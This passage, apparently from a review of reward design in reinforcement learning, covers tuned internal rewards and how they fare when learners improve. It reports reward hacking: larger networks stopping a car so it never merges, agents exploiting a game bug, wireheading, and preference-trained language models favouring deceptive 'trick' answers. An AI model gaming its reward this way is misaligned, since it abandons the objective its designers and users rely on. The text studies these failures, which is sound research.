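| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
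| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best reward function rewards the learner for opening a box, even if it does not go on to eat. In the step condition, the reward for a half-open box is negative, but it is 0.04 higher than for any other hungry state. Since the learner only compares its options, this works like a bonus of 0.04 for opening a box.

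With the objective reward, the learner gets −0.01 on every step of the first half of the step condition, whatever it does. Opening a box earns no more than walking into a wall, so the learner has no reason to practice it. The 0.04 reward gives it a reason. By the time food appears, it has already learned where the boxes are, how to get from one to the other and how to open them. From step 10,000 it eats at a nearly constant rate, while the learner with the objective reward starts slowly and speeds up as it learns that opening boxes leads to food. A bonus that faded away during the first 10,000 steps would not prepare the learner in this way.

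The best reward also changes the final routine. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, longer than the average walk between the boxes, so going back and forth is usually better than waiting beside one box. The learner with the best reward goes back and forth, while the one with the objective reward mostly stays near one box. Some other rewards led the learner to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but it then spent too little time eating and scored lower.

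Singh and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to the learners' short lives. Given enough time in an unchanging world, Q-learning would find the best routine with the plain objective reward. In the step condition, however, the reward also supplies information the learner could not get from its own experience. During its first 10,000 steps, the learner has no evidence that the boxes will ever contain food, but the outer search has scored thousands of lives in which they did. A much faster learner would need this information less, because it could master the boxes soon after the first meal and would lose little by ignoring them until then.

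Some of the gain is unrelated to the boxes. The learner's starting estimates are random numbers very close to 0. With a reward of −0.05 for nearly every hungry step, a learner that never ate would collect a discounted total of about −5, so an estimate near 0 is optimistic and the learner tries everything. An objective reward with a small penalty for hunger has the same effect, and the search selected such a penalty in both conditions. The simplest objective reward gives 0 for every hungry step, so it cannot make the estimates optimistic. Singh and colleagues presume that this is why the best reward beat it by a large margin.

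The optimism fades as the estimates become accurate, so this part of the reward stops mattering in a long life. The extra reward for a half-open box and the penalty for eating fish in Fish-or-Bait persist.

### A reward that suited almost every learner

In the last of their five experiments, Sorg and colleagues used Acrobot, a standard test problem designed by other researchers. Acrobot is a two-link arm that hangs from a fixed joint and has a motor only at the joint between the links. The learner has to swing the tip up to one link's length above the fixed joint, and the score is minus the number of steps it takes to do this 50 times.

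The arm's angles and speeds vary continuously, so the learner cannot keep a separate entry for every state. It divides each angle and speed into k ranges in 48 overlapping ways and combines the results into an estimate. With a small k, each experience affects the estimates for many similar situations, so learning spreads quickly but the estimates are coarse. A larger k makes finer distinctions but spreads learning less. Neither a small nor a large k is clearly better, and Sorg and colleagues repeated the experiment for a range of values.

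The candidate rewards had the form β_E + β_h · h, where h is the height of the tip, from −1 at the bottom to 1 at the top, with the goal at 0.5. The objective reward is −1 at every step, so β_E = −1 and β_h = 0. At every value of k, the search arrived at roughly the same reward:

    reward = −0.1 + h

It improved the score at every resolution except k = 2, where the estimates were too coarse for the learner to use the height. For many values of k, changing the reward helped more than changing k would have.

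This is their only experiment in which the best reward stayed the same when they varied one of the learner's limits, probably because the height term makes up for a different limit. With −1 at every step, the learner gets no sign that it is getting closer to the goal until it first reaches it. The height term provides that sign from the start, and a learner with fine ranges needs it as much as one with coarse ranges. The learning rule and the number of attempts, which probably matter more for the height term, stayed the same throughout.

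The choice of candidate rewards also limited how much the results could differ between learners. As with the birds' rewards, only the signs and the ratio of the weights matter, so the search chose little more than one number. More reward terms might have revealed differences.

This reward could fail with a more skilled learner. It is positive whenever the tip is higher than 0.1, but the attempt ends only at 0.5. Because the learner does not discount future reward, one that could keep the tip between those heights would collect more by hovering there indefinitely than by finishing. This would be very hard with a motor only at the middle joint, and the learners in the experiment did well, so they clearly had not found a way. Sorg and colleagues did not test the reward on a learner with finer control.

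## What happens in theory when the learner's limit is removed

In nearly all the experiments so far, the designer tuned a new reward for each learner. If the designer improves the learner but keeps the old reward, the result depends on the kind of reward. Some extra rewards cancel out for a learner that maximises well, and others fade as it gains experience. The rest remain, and a better learner may pursue them more effectively than the old one could, to the detriment of the objective.

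### Six types of learner

Sorg and colleagues compare six types of learner that differ in their internal reward and in how freely the designer can choose everything else, such as the learning rule, memory and planning depth.

| Internal reward | Learner settled in advance | Best learner the designer can afford | Best learner with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Best reward from a search | 4 | 5 | 6 |

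Moving right or down in the table never lowers the score, because each move only adds options to the search. Sorg and colleagues' central claim is that type 5 will often beat type 2, so a separate reward helps even after the designer has improved the learner as far as the budget allows. Finding the best learner within that budget is rarely feasible, so their experiments compare type 4 with type 1 instead.

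The conjecture that a learner without limits gains nothing from a separate reward means that types 3 and 6 tie. Here, "no limits" means that the designer can choose any rule that assigns an action to each possible history. A type 3 learner could then do whatever a type 6 learner does, so the tie is almost true by definition. The 2010 paper states the conjecture as a tie between types 5 and 6, but its reason, that unlimited learners can maximise the objective directly, fits types 3 and 6, and Sorg's thesis states it that way. A tie between types 5 and 6 would mean that a good reward can make up for any limit, but the bird that could not see its worms reached only 65 per cent of the best rate even with its tuned reward.

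A learner without limits still has to explore because it does not know which environment it is in. To belong to type 3, it must also add up rewards the way the designer does, so a perfect planner that discounts future reward does not qualify if the designer counts the undiscounted total.

Every cell of the table pairs a learner with a reward that suits it, so the table doesn't cover the case where a designer removes the learner's limits but keeps the reward tuned for the limited learner. The conjecture implies that the improved learner no longer needs the old reward, but that reward may still do harm.

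### How much a perfect maximiser can lose

A simple inequality limits the harm. Suppose that the internal reward is the objective reward plus an extra term, and that the learner maximises the total perfectly. Let J(π) be the total objective reward that a policy π brings on average, and G(π) the total extra reward. Let π* be the best policy for the objective and π′ the one that the learner chooses. Since the learner prefers π′,

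    J(π′) + G(π′) ≥ J(π*) + G(π*)

and therefore

    J(π*) − J(π′) ≤ G(π′) − G(π*)

A learner that perfectly maximises its total reward gives up at most as much objective reward as it gains in extra reward. An extra term is therefore harmless to it if all policies earn the same amount of that term, and nearly harmless if the amounts differ little. A limited learner can lose more objective reward than this, or gain some.

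### Extra rewards that cancel out

Potential-based shaping is an extra reward that every policy earns in the same amount. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state, and the learner receives the following extra reward for moving from state s to state s′:

    F(s, a, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this term leaves the best policies unchanged. The proof takes one line. Over a life that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

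    [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …  =  −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero, and the total depends only on the starting state, which the learner does not choose. In a life that ends after T steps, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains, so the designer has to give all final states the same potential.

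A reward of this form removes the gain that the simulated cyclist made by riding in circles. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the rider loses on the way out what it gained on the way in. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) give this as the intuition for the case without discounting, where no cycle of states may yield a net extra reward. They add that a generalisation of this condition is necessary and sufficient for keeping the best policy. Other extra rewards can be safe in a particular task, such as a penalty on an action that is already a bad choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in each task. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) extended the original result to games with several learners, where the shaping term does not change the Nash equilibria,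 the combinations of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

The proof makes no assumptions about the learner, so it still holds after the learner improves. Shaping changes only the path to the best policy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner with a shaping reward makes the same updates as a learner without one whose initial Q-values include the potential. For example, the constant c that Sorg added to the objective reward in Fish-or-Bait equals a shaping reward with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, so its effect wears off.

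The same property restricts what shaping can do for a limited learner. Shaping helps a learner that plans too few steps ahead. If the potential equals the true value of each state, a learner that looks only one step ahead picks the best action, although the designer must have solved the task to know those values. Shaping cannot help the bird in Dark Room, which plans without a depth limit but in a wrong model. The proof holds for any model, including a wrong one, so adding a potential would leave the bird's plans unchanged and it would keep entering the dark room. Sorg likewise concludes that even the best shaping rewards are suboptimal for some learners and environments.

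### Bonuses that shrink with experience

The bonuses that fade come from a comparison with an ideal, Bayes-optimal learner. This learner assigns a probability to each environment it might be in, and its plans account for how future observations will change those probabilities. It needs no bonus because it already explores whenever the information is worth more than the reward it gives up to get it. In most cases this planning takes far too much computation, because it has to cover every state of belief the learner might reach.

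Sorg starts from a learner that needs less computation. It updates its beliefs correctly after every step, but it plans as if the average of the possible environments were the real one and its beliefs would never change, so it assigns no value to gaining information. Kolter and Ng (2009) compensated by adding a constant multiple of Dark Room's bonus for unfamiliar actions, 1/(n + 1). Sorg reports that they proved the learner then approximates the ideal one after a number of steps that grows only polynomially. The proof assumes that the learner knows the reward function and that experience with one action gives no information about the others.

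Sorg's own bonus measures the learner's uncertainty as the sum of two terms, one proportional to the standard deviation of the estimated reward and the other to the square root of the summed variances of the estimated transition probabilities. Because these terms measure uncertainty about the odds, a learner that has tossed a fair coin a thousand times gets a bonus close to zero, even though each toss is still unpredictable. When the learner's initial beliefs treat all actions separately, the bonus for an action falls roughly as 1/√n after n tries. When the learner knows that its environment is deterministic, one try is enough to remove the bonus. Sorg proves that, with suitable constants and a correct set of initial beliefs, the learner follows a nearly optimal policy on all but a polynomially bounded number of steps, with high probability.

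One of Sorg's tests varies how much the learner knows at the start. The environment is a chain of five states. One action moves the learner along the chain and gives a reward of 1 at the far end, while the other returns it to the start and gives a reward of 0.2. Each action has the opposite effect one time in five. The score is the total reward over 1,000 steps, and the best policy scores about 3,677.

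| What the learner knows at the start | No bonus | Variance bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except one slip probability | 3,642 | 3,645 |
| Everything except a slip probability for each action | 3,257 | 3,637 |
| Nothing about how the states are connected | 3,078 | 3,465 |

Sorg tuned the size of the bonus separately for each row. The bonus adds almost 400 points for the two less informed learners and has no measurable effect for the best informed one, given standard errors of 20 to 50. As the conjecture predicts, the gain from a separate reward disappears as the learner approaches the ideal.

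If the bonus stays in place after an upgrade, the inequality above limits the loss. For example, the reward tuned for Dark Room has a weight of 0.267 for eating and 0.047 for unfamiliar actions. If there are a hundred state-action pairs, the terms 1/(n + 1) sum to at most about 820 over 200,000 steps. At those weights, the bonuses are worth at most about 145 worms, while the best policy eats about 18,000. A perfect maximiser would therefore eat less than 1 per cent fewer worms than the best policy, and the percentage would be smaller over a longer life.

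The damage can still be serious if it happens early and the learner cannot undo it. Sorg also tests the bonus in the game Hunt the Wumpus, where exploring too much can kill the learner for good.

### Rewards that last

The recency bonus for the bird with hidden worms does not fade, and its weight was 0.989, compared with 0.147 for eating. Sorg and colleagues did not test this reward on a bird with a full memory, but a hand calculation gives a good idea of what would happen.

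Repeating an action last taken c steps ago gives 0.989/c less reward than taking a completely fresh action. Eating a worm gives a reward of 0.147, which offsets a single repeat when c is about 6.7, but the trip to the next worm consists almost entirely of repeats.

Suppose the bird now remembers which corridors it has checked and foresees how its actions will change the recency bonus. It could then visit the corridors in a fixed order, which takes 16 moves per round. After a meal, the new worm is in the next corridor half the time and in the one after that otherwise, so the bird eats two worms per round on average. With one step for each meal, a round takes 18 steps, or nine per worm, close to the best possible figure of 8.7.

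But the bonus also rewards useless actions. The grid has nine squares and five actions, which gives 45 combinations while the bird is hungry and has no worm on its square. Sixteen of these are the moves of the round, and the other 29 are walking into a wall or trying to eat where there is no worm. If a round consists of k different actions, the bird last took each of them k steps ago, so the repetition penalties add up to k · 0.989/k = 0.989 per round. Two worms bring 0.294 per round. Neither total depends on the length of the round, so the bird always earns 0.695 less per round than fresh actions would, and a longer round spreads this shortfall over more steps.

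| Routine | Steps per round | Internal reward per step | Worms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight round | 18 | 0.950 | 0.111 |
| Half of the useless actions in each round, alternating | about 33 | 0.974 | 0.062 |
| All the useless actions in each round | 47 | 0.974 | 0.043 |

These figures ignore small differences in length between rounds. A perfect maximiser would choose something close to the two longer routines and eat about 0.05 worms per step. That is less than half the best rate of 0.1153, and less than the 0.0745 that the bird without memory achieved with the same reward. The bird without memory plans as if the current bonuses were fixed, which probably keeps it from prolonging its rounds on purpose. This calculation does not cover a bird that has a memory but still plans this way, and such a bird might do better.

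The inequality gives no useful guarantee here, because two policies can differ by up to 0.989 per step in recency bonus, which is worth 6.7 worms, while no bird can eat more than 0.1153 worms per step. In general, a lasting extra reward is safe for a perfect maximiser only if its weight is small compared with the objective, or if the best policy for the objective also earns most of that reward.

### Inherited tastes and better information

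Economists have studied the same problem with evolution as the designer. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people enjoy food or sex for their own sake instead of caring only about descendants. In their model, an agent decides whether to accept an option, such as eating a particular meal. It succeeds, meaning that it survives to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it refuses. It sees only a noisy signal of each probability and has to turn both signals into estimates by the same rule, because evolution cannot build in a separate rule for every situation. The agent values success at 1 and the act of accepting at y. It therefore accepts when

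    y + (estimated p − estimated q) > 0

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y is 0 if the two choices really are equally good, on average, in cases where the agent thinks they are. Otherwise evolution does better with a taste for the act, or a distaste for it. The taste has to correct the agent's error in these close cases, because a small change in y alters no other decisions. An agent can overestimate an option on average and still need a taste for it, if it underestimates the option when it is close to undecided. The taste also tends to be stronger where the agent's information is poor. They mention blinking, where people are unlikely to have reliable evidence that holding off is a good idea and the urge is almost irresistible after a few seconds.

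One of their examples is simple enough to extend to an agent that becomes better informed. The probability p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The probability q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal of it is a random number between 0 and 1. On average the agent overestimates the value of refusing, and the best taste for accepting is y = 1/3. Now suppose that the agent learns the true value of q and keeps its old taste. Its success rates, which Samuelson and Swinkels do not calculate but which follow from their numbers, are:

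| Agent | No taste for accepting (y = 0) | Evolved taste (y = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Useless signal of q | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Knows q exactly | 55.6% | 50.0% |

The informed agent should accept only when p is above 1/3. With the old taste, it accepts everything and does worse than before it learned the truth.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary draft, describe a taste with a milder effect. An agent has to choose a number x as close as possible to an unknown state of the world. The agent observes a signal t but cannot observe evolution's signal s, which was built up over many generations. In the best arrangement, the agent loses fitness as x moves away from the true state, and it also has a built-in dislike of moving x away from s. The weight on this dislike is λ/(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the two signals' combined precision that comes from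 s. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error.

If both signals have an error variance of 1, the weight is 1 and the agent chooses the midpoint between s and t, with an error variance of 0.5. If the agent's own signal then improves to a variance of 1/9, an agent with the old taste still chooses the midpoint, and its error variance falls to 0.28. It would reach 0.11 by caring about fitness alone, and 0.10 with a new weight of 1/9. Once the agent's signal is more than three times as precise as evolution's, keeping the old taste is worse than caring about fitness alone.

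The better informed agent improves in this example because its dislike of moving away from s carries real information, even though the agent now gives that information too much weight. It gets worse in the other example because the taste for accepting was cancelling an error, and once that error is gone, the taste introduces a new one.

### Five ways to become more capable

"More capable" can mean that a learner maximises better, has better information, lives longer, has more options, or can reach its own reward signal. These changes affect the three kinds of extra reward differently.

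| What improves | Potential-based shaping | Bonuses that shrink with knowledge | Lasting rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | Best policy unchanged | Some needless exploration early on | Learner collects the extra reward more thoroughly |
| Information | Best policy unchanged | Bonus shrinks sooner | Correction outlives the error |
| Lifespan | Best policy unchanged | Bonus matters less and less | Learner may keep to a strategy for a short life |
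| Options | Best policy still the right one if the new states have potentials | New burst of exploration | New ways to earn the reward without the result |
| Control of the reward signal | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Better maximising helps only if the learner's other limits don't interfere. When the worms were hidden and the bird used the objective reward, planning further ahead made it perform worse. This is consistent with the ordering of the six types, since the feasible learners in types 2 and 5 plan to the best depth, which is not necessarily the greatest.

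When the learner improves by getting better information, the form of a shrinking bonus matters. A bonus based on the learner's uncertainty disappears once the learner knows the answer, however it found out. A bonus based on the number of tries shrinks only as the learner makes them, so a learner given a reliable map still gets a bonus the first time it visits each place on the map.

Fish-or-Bait illustrated the case of a longer life. New options are harder to plan for, because the outer search never scored a life in which they existed. Rayo and Robson give contraception as an example. The inherited utility function rewards sex, which used to lead to offspring and now often does not. They conclude that the mechanism may no longer be optimal under modern conditions.

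The arguments above assume that the learner earns its reward by reaching certain states. If it can set the reward itself, a perfect maximiser will do that and ignore the rest of the task, even when it is given the objective reward. Researchers call this wireheading.

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a philosophy talk, argues that natural agents avoid this because they do not treat the reward signal as their goal. On this account, the signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, called basic value, that the mind tries to estimate and pursue. A signal that the agent has produced itself is misleading evidence, and the agent can disregard it in the same way that people disregard an optical illusion once they understand it. Information can also change what the agent wants directly: someone who reads that a doughnut has 600 calories may want it less.

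A learner of this kind might cope better with an outdated reward, because it could learn that the reward was misleading. But ordinary trial-and-error learning finds the true value only if the signal is right on average at each step. de Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal is sugar, so it never learns the right values. If basic value is the designer's objective, compensating rewards break this condition on purpose. For example, the bird earns its recency bonus whether or not there is a worm nearby. The learner would have to find out from some other source that the reward is biased, and in which direction.

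## Experiments that changed the learner and kept the reward

The losses in the last section apply to learners that maximise perfectly. Real learners improve piecemeal, when a designer gives them a larger network, a memory, a different learning rule or more training. Four studies made changes of this kind and kept the reward fixed. Their results seem to conflict. In one study, a reward tuned for one type of learner also worked for another. In the other three, the reward often worked much worse after the change.

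### A learned reward given to a new learner

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used a neural network as the reward function. At every step the network takes as input the learner's whole life so far, including the objective rewards it has collected, and outputs one number, which the learner tries to maximise. The learner starts each life with a random policy and improves it with an actor-critic method, which makes an action more likely if the reward that followed was higher than expected. This adjustment is differentiable, so the outer search can calculate how a small change in the reward network would have altered the learner's later behavior, and change the network to raise the objective score. The search follows the effect through only five policy adjustments at a time, and another network estimates the objective reward the learner will collect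 in the rest of its life.

The main test used a room of five by five squares with three objects. An attempt ended when the learner touched an object or after ten steps, and a life lasted fifty attempts. In each life, object A had a fixed value between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The reward network learned to push the learner towards A and C in the early attempts, then towards whichever had turned out better, and always away from B.

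Zheng and colleagues then gave the finished reward to three groups of new learners that the search had never trained, and it helped all of them. In the first group, left and right were swapped, and so were up and down. The second group had four extra actions for moving diagonally, and the third learned by Q-learning.

For comparison, they tested two methods that pass on a policy instead of a reward. One of them, RL², is a network with memory that has learned over many lives how to adapt to a new one. With the original actions, RL² did better than the learned reward because it had already learned how to walk around the room and the other learners had not. Both policy methods did badly with the swapped actions, and neither could be used with extra actions or a new learning rule.

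Zheng and colleagues explain this by saying that a reward stores what the learner should strive for, while a policy stores how it should behave. Knowledge in a reward affects behavior only through learning, so it acts slowly, but it still applies when the means of reaching the goal change. Their reward network responds to how the situation changes, regardless of which action caused the change.

The experiment shows that a tuned reward can carry over to a different learner, but not that it carries over to a better one. There is no evidence that the Q-learners were more capable than the actor-critic learners, and both lived equally long in the same room. Zheng and colleagues compared Q-learners that used the tuned reward with Q-learners that used the objective reward. They did not include a reward tuned for Q-learning, so the comparison cannot measure how much performance was lost in the transfer.

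The task also made it likely that different learners would need the same reward. By a hand calculation, a learner that always picks C earns an average of 0.25 per attempt, and one that knows the values of A and C and picks the better earns about 0.40. Trying both before choosing raises the average total in any life of four attempts or more, so with fifty attempts almost any learner should try both. Sorg's Fish-or-Bait learners, by contrast, had lifespans close to the point where the best reward reverses.

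Another of their experiments, in which A and C swap values every 250 attempts, would have been a harder test. The reward network learned to penalise the currently better object a few attempts before each swap, which made the policy less fixed and let the learner recover faster. This reward compensates for the learner's slowness to change its habits. A learner that could switch immediately would only lose by giving up the better object early. The published transfer tests all used fixed values.

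### Thousands of rewards for one task

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, reused the hunger and thirst task of Singh and colleagues to test whether a reward that works well for one learner works well for another. They divided the learner's life into attempts of 200 steps. The objective score was the number of steps on which the learner was not hungry, summed over training, so a learner that found the right behavior earlier scored higher. As before, a reward assigned a number to each combination of hunger and thirst. After they dropped candidates that plainly favored drinking forever, 5,196 rewards remained.

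They trained a Q-learner for 2,000 attempts with each reward, and repeated this with other discount factors and another learning rate. They ranked the rewards by score for each version of the learner and compared the rankings. They also took 107 rewards written by human experts and ranked them under each of four learning algorithms, with 5,000 attempts each. Two of the algorithms, PPO and A2C, adjust a policy directly. DDQN is a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network in place of the table.

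| Learners compared | Rewards ranked | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
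| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean unrelated ones. At 0.07, two learners agree on which of two rewards is better only about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Part of the disagreement is noise, because each score is an average over ten runs, and even the same learner tested twice would not rank the rewards identically.

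Booth and colleagues therefore repeated the most extreme cases with many more runs. One reward gives 0.1 when the learner is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 runs with this reward, the Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.8 scored about 94,000, and the more far-sighted one, with a discount factor of 0.99, scored about 13,000. A likely reason is the optimism that also affected the learners in Boxes. It lasts longer here for the far-sighted learner because, with −1 on nearly every step, its estimates have to fall towards −100, compared with −5 at a discount factor of 0.8.

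Switching the algorithm produced the largest gap. With a reward of −0.1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.2 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither, DDQN scored 232,055 and A2C scored 107. These figures overstate the difference because they come from the reward with the largest gap, and part of such a gap is due to luck. In thirty new runs, DDQN averaged about 139,000 and A2C about 15,000, still a ninefold difference.

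In a separate study, Booth and colleagues asked the experts who wrote the 107 rewards, thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Each had an hour and trained at least three learners. Of the 22 whose results could be judged, 15 submitted a reward that did clearly worse, with at least one of three standard algorithms, than another they had tried. One person tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN but then submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

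Booth and colleagues also tested every submitted reward with a nearly perfect maximiser. They used value iteration, a planning method that calculates the best policy almost exactly, to find the best policy for each reward, then checked whether it fed the learner as well as the best policy for the objective. It did for 25 of the 30 rewards when food and water were in neighboring corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners.

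One failed reward gives −0.05 when the learner is both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it is only one of these, and 1 when it is neither. Thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step, so a learner that walks three steps from the water to the food arrives still able to eat 73 per cent of the time, but after a nine-step walk only 39 per cent of the time. Staying at the water and drinking gives 0.5 on almost every step without any risk, so a perfect planner never leaves when the food is nine steps away. A weaker learner might still go and eat because it had not worked out that staying brings more reward.

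### Stronger learners with a flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, raised the learner's abilities, mainly by making its neural network a hundred to ten thousand times larger. They wrote nine deliberately flawed internal rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social distancing rules in an epidemic, playing the video game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. They trained learners on each flawed reward and scored them by the objective reward.

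| Task | Flaw in the internal reward | Objective score with larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for accelerating too small | No drop |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of travel time | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Sudden drop |
| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | No drop |
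| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Sudden drop |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No drop |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting instead of points | No drop |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of total cost | Gradual drop |

The clearest case is a traffic task in which cars from a side road join a highway. The objective is a short average travel time, but the internal reward is a high average speed. Small networks learned to let their car merge, which slows the others a little. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the side road and never let it merge. The many cars on the highway kept their speed, so average speed rose, but the people in the stopped car never arrived. The reward was just as wrong for the small networks, but they had not found this way to earn it.

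The insulin reward had a subtler fault, because it measured only the risk of dangerously low blood sugar while the objective also counted the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk further by using more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, extra insulin is worth its cost only if it prevents at least one visit for every 4,200 units or so, and the larger networks' extra insulin did not prevent that many.

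In Riverraid the flaw did no harm. The internal reward favored staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the objective was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints. However, some learners found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game keeps running, which earned them a high internal reward.

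Pan and colleagues also varied three other abilities, each in one task. When they let the cars control their acceleration more finely, the internal reward stayed about the same and the objective score fell. More infection testing in the epidemic task, which gives the learner better information, lowered the objective score slightly. In Riverraid, longer training with too little weight on smooth movement first raised and then lowered the objective score. Giving smooth movement too little weight did no harm when only the networks grew, so a reward that works after one kind of improvement may fail after another.

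Checking these rewards in advance would have revealed little wrong with most of them. In nearly every task, attempts that earned more internal reward also tended to score higher on the objective, even for learners that later exploited the flaw. The correlation was negative only in the merging task with average speed as the reward. The correlation was also lower for fully trained learners than for beginners, so checking a reward on a beginner makes it look better than it is.

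The change in behavior was also hard to detect afterwards. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a small network that people had judged acceptable. A detector's score is how often it rates a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so a good detector should score close to 100 per cent and guessing would score 50. The best detector on the epidemic task scored 88 per cent there, but only 57 per cent on one of the traffic tasks. Another scored 89 per cent on a traffic task and 45 per cent on the epidemic task.

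This is the strongest of the four studies on what a fixed reward does as a learner improves, but people wrote its rewards to be wrong in a particular way instead of tuning them for the weaker learners. The networks were also tiny by present standards, and the one used as the acceptable example for the merging task had a single hidden layer of four units. The study found a sudden drop in four of nine cases chosen to make one possible, which shows that such drops can happen but not how often they would happen with a reward that an outer search had selected because it worked.

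### Why a fixed reward can work and then fail

Two recent theoretical papers on rewards learned from data help to explain the rise and sudden fall. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a learned reward with a small enough average error guarantees a policy close to the best one. But a reward with low error on the data can still lead to a bad policy, mainly because the learner, as it improves, moves into situations that were rare in the data.

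*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a formula for the effect in language models that developers train on people's preferences between answers. The learned reward r for an answer is a mixture of its true quality q and an irrelevant feature s that people happened to prefer in the data:

    r = α · q + (1 − α) · s

Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/λ), which grows with the answer's reward r, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The parameter λ sets how closely the model must stay to its original behavior, so a smaller λ means stronger optimization of the same reward.

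In an example with invented numbers, α is 0.4. Before training, 30 per cent of answers are good (q = 1, s = 0), a few are tricks that only look good (q = 0, s = 1), and the rest are plainly bad (q = 0, s = 0). The reward is 0.4 for a good answer, 0.6 for a trick and 0 for a plainly bad answer.

| λ | Good answers if 1 in 100 is a trick at first | Good answers if 1 in 10,000 is a trick at first |
|---|---|---|
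| Before training | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 35% | 98% |
| 0.03 | 4% | 79% |
| 0.02 | 0.1% | 12% |

Among the original answers, nearly everything the reward rates highly is good, so moderate optimisation helps a lot. Harder optimisation finds the tricks, and every further step makes the answers worse. The rarer the trick, the better the results look before they decline. A test of this reward at λ = 0.05 in the right-hand column would show 98 per cent good answers and no sign of a problem.

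It is also hard to predict when a reward will fail, because the turning point depends on how rare the trick is and how much the reward overrates it, and a designer who knew both would correct the reward. The example changes only the strength of optimisation, in a model simple enough to solve exactly, and does not show where current language models fall on such a curve.

### Exploration bonuses and a learner with memory

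*RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) tested eight exploration bonuses from earlier research on learners with and without memory. The learner's policy was either a plain network or one with an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next. The rest of the training procedure stayed the same, and each learner had ten million steps. In the first level of Super Mario Bros, the learner received only the bonus and was scored on how far it got. In the second task, it had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 16-by-16 grid, and it received the bonus on top of the task reward.

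Some of the bonuses did much worse when the learner had a memory, in this case an LSTM. The plain network worked better for six of the eight bonuses in Super Mario Bros and for all eight in the key task. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because the LSTM gives the learner information about the current attempt, while most of the bonuses reward what is new over the whole of training.

The two bonuses that worked better with memory in Super Mario Bros fit this explanation, since both measure novelty within a single attempt. The results of Malegaonkar and colleagues also fit, because a bonus for novelty within an attempt helped some networks with memory and hurt the one without it. The key task does not fit, because the two bonuses from Super Mario Bros did better there without memory.

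The result is weak evidence about better learners, because the LSTM may not have made the learner better. The LSTM also has to be trained, and Yuan and colleagues kept the training settings and number of steps the same, so the learner might have scored lower with any reward. At most, it follows that a designer who adds memory cannot assume the old bonus still suits the learner.

Bonuses also lowered scores where poor exploration was not the main problem. In the Atari game Gravitar, a learner scored 1,060 with only the game's own reward, and between 130 and 836 with the seven bonuses that Yuan and colleagues tried. In Seaquest, the same learner scored 942 without a bonus and up to 8,691 with one.

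### Rewards that describe a goal and rewards that help a weak learner

The four studies partly address different questions. One is whether the behavior that earns the most internal reward is the behavior the designer wants, which depends on the reward, the environment and how the learner discounts the future, but not on how clever the learner is. The other is how fast a particular learner learns that behavior, which depends heavily on the learner.

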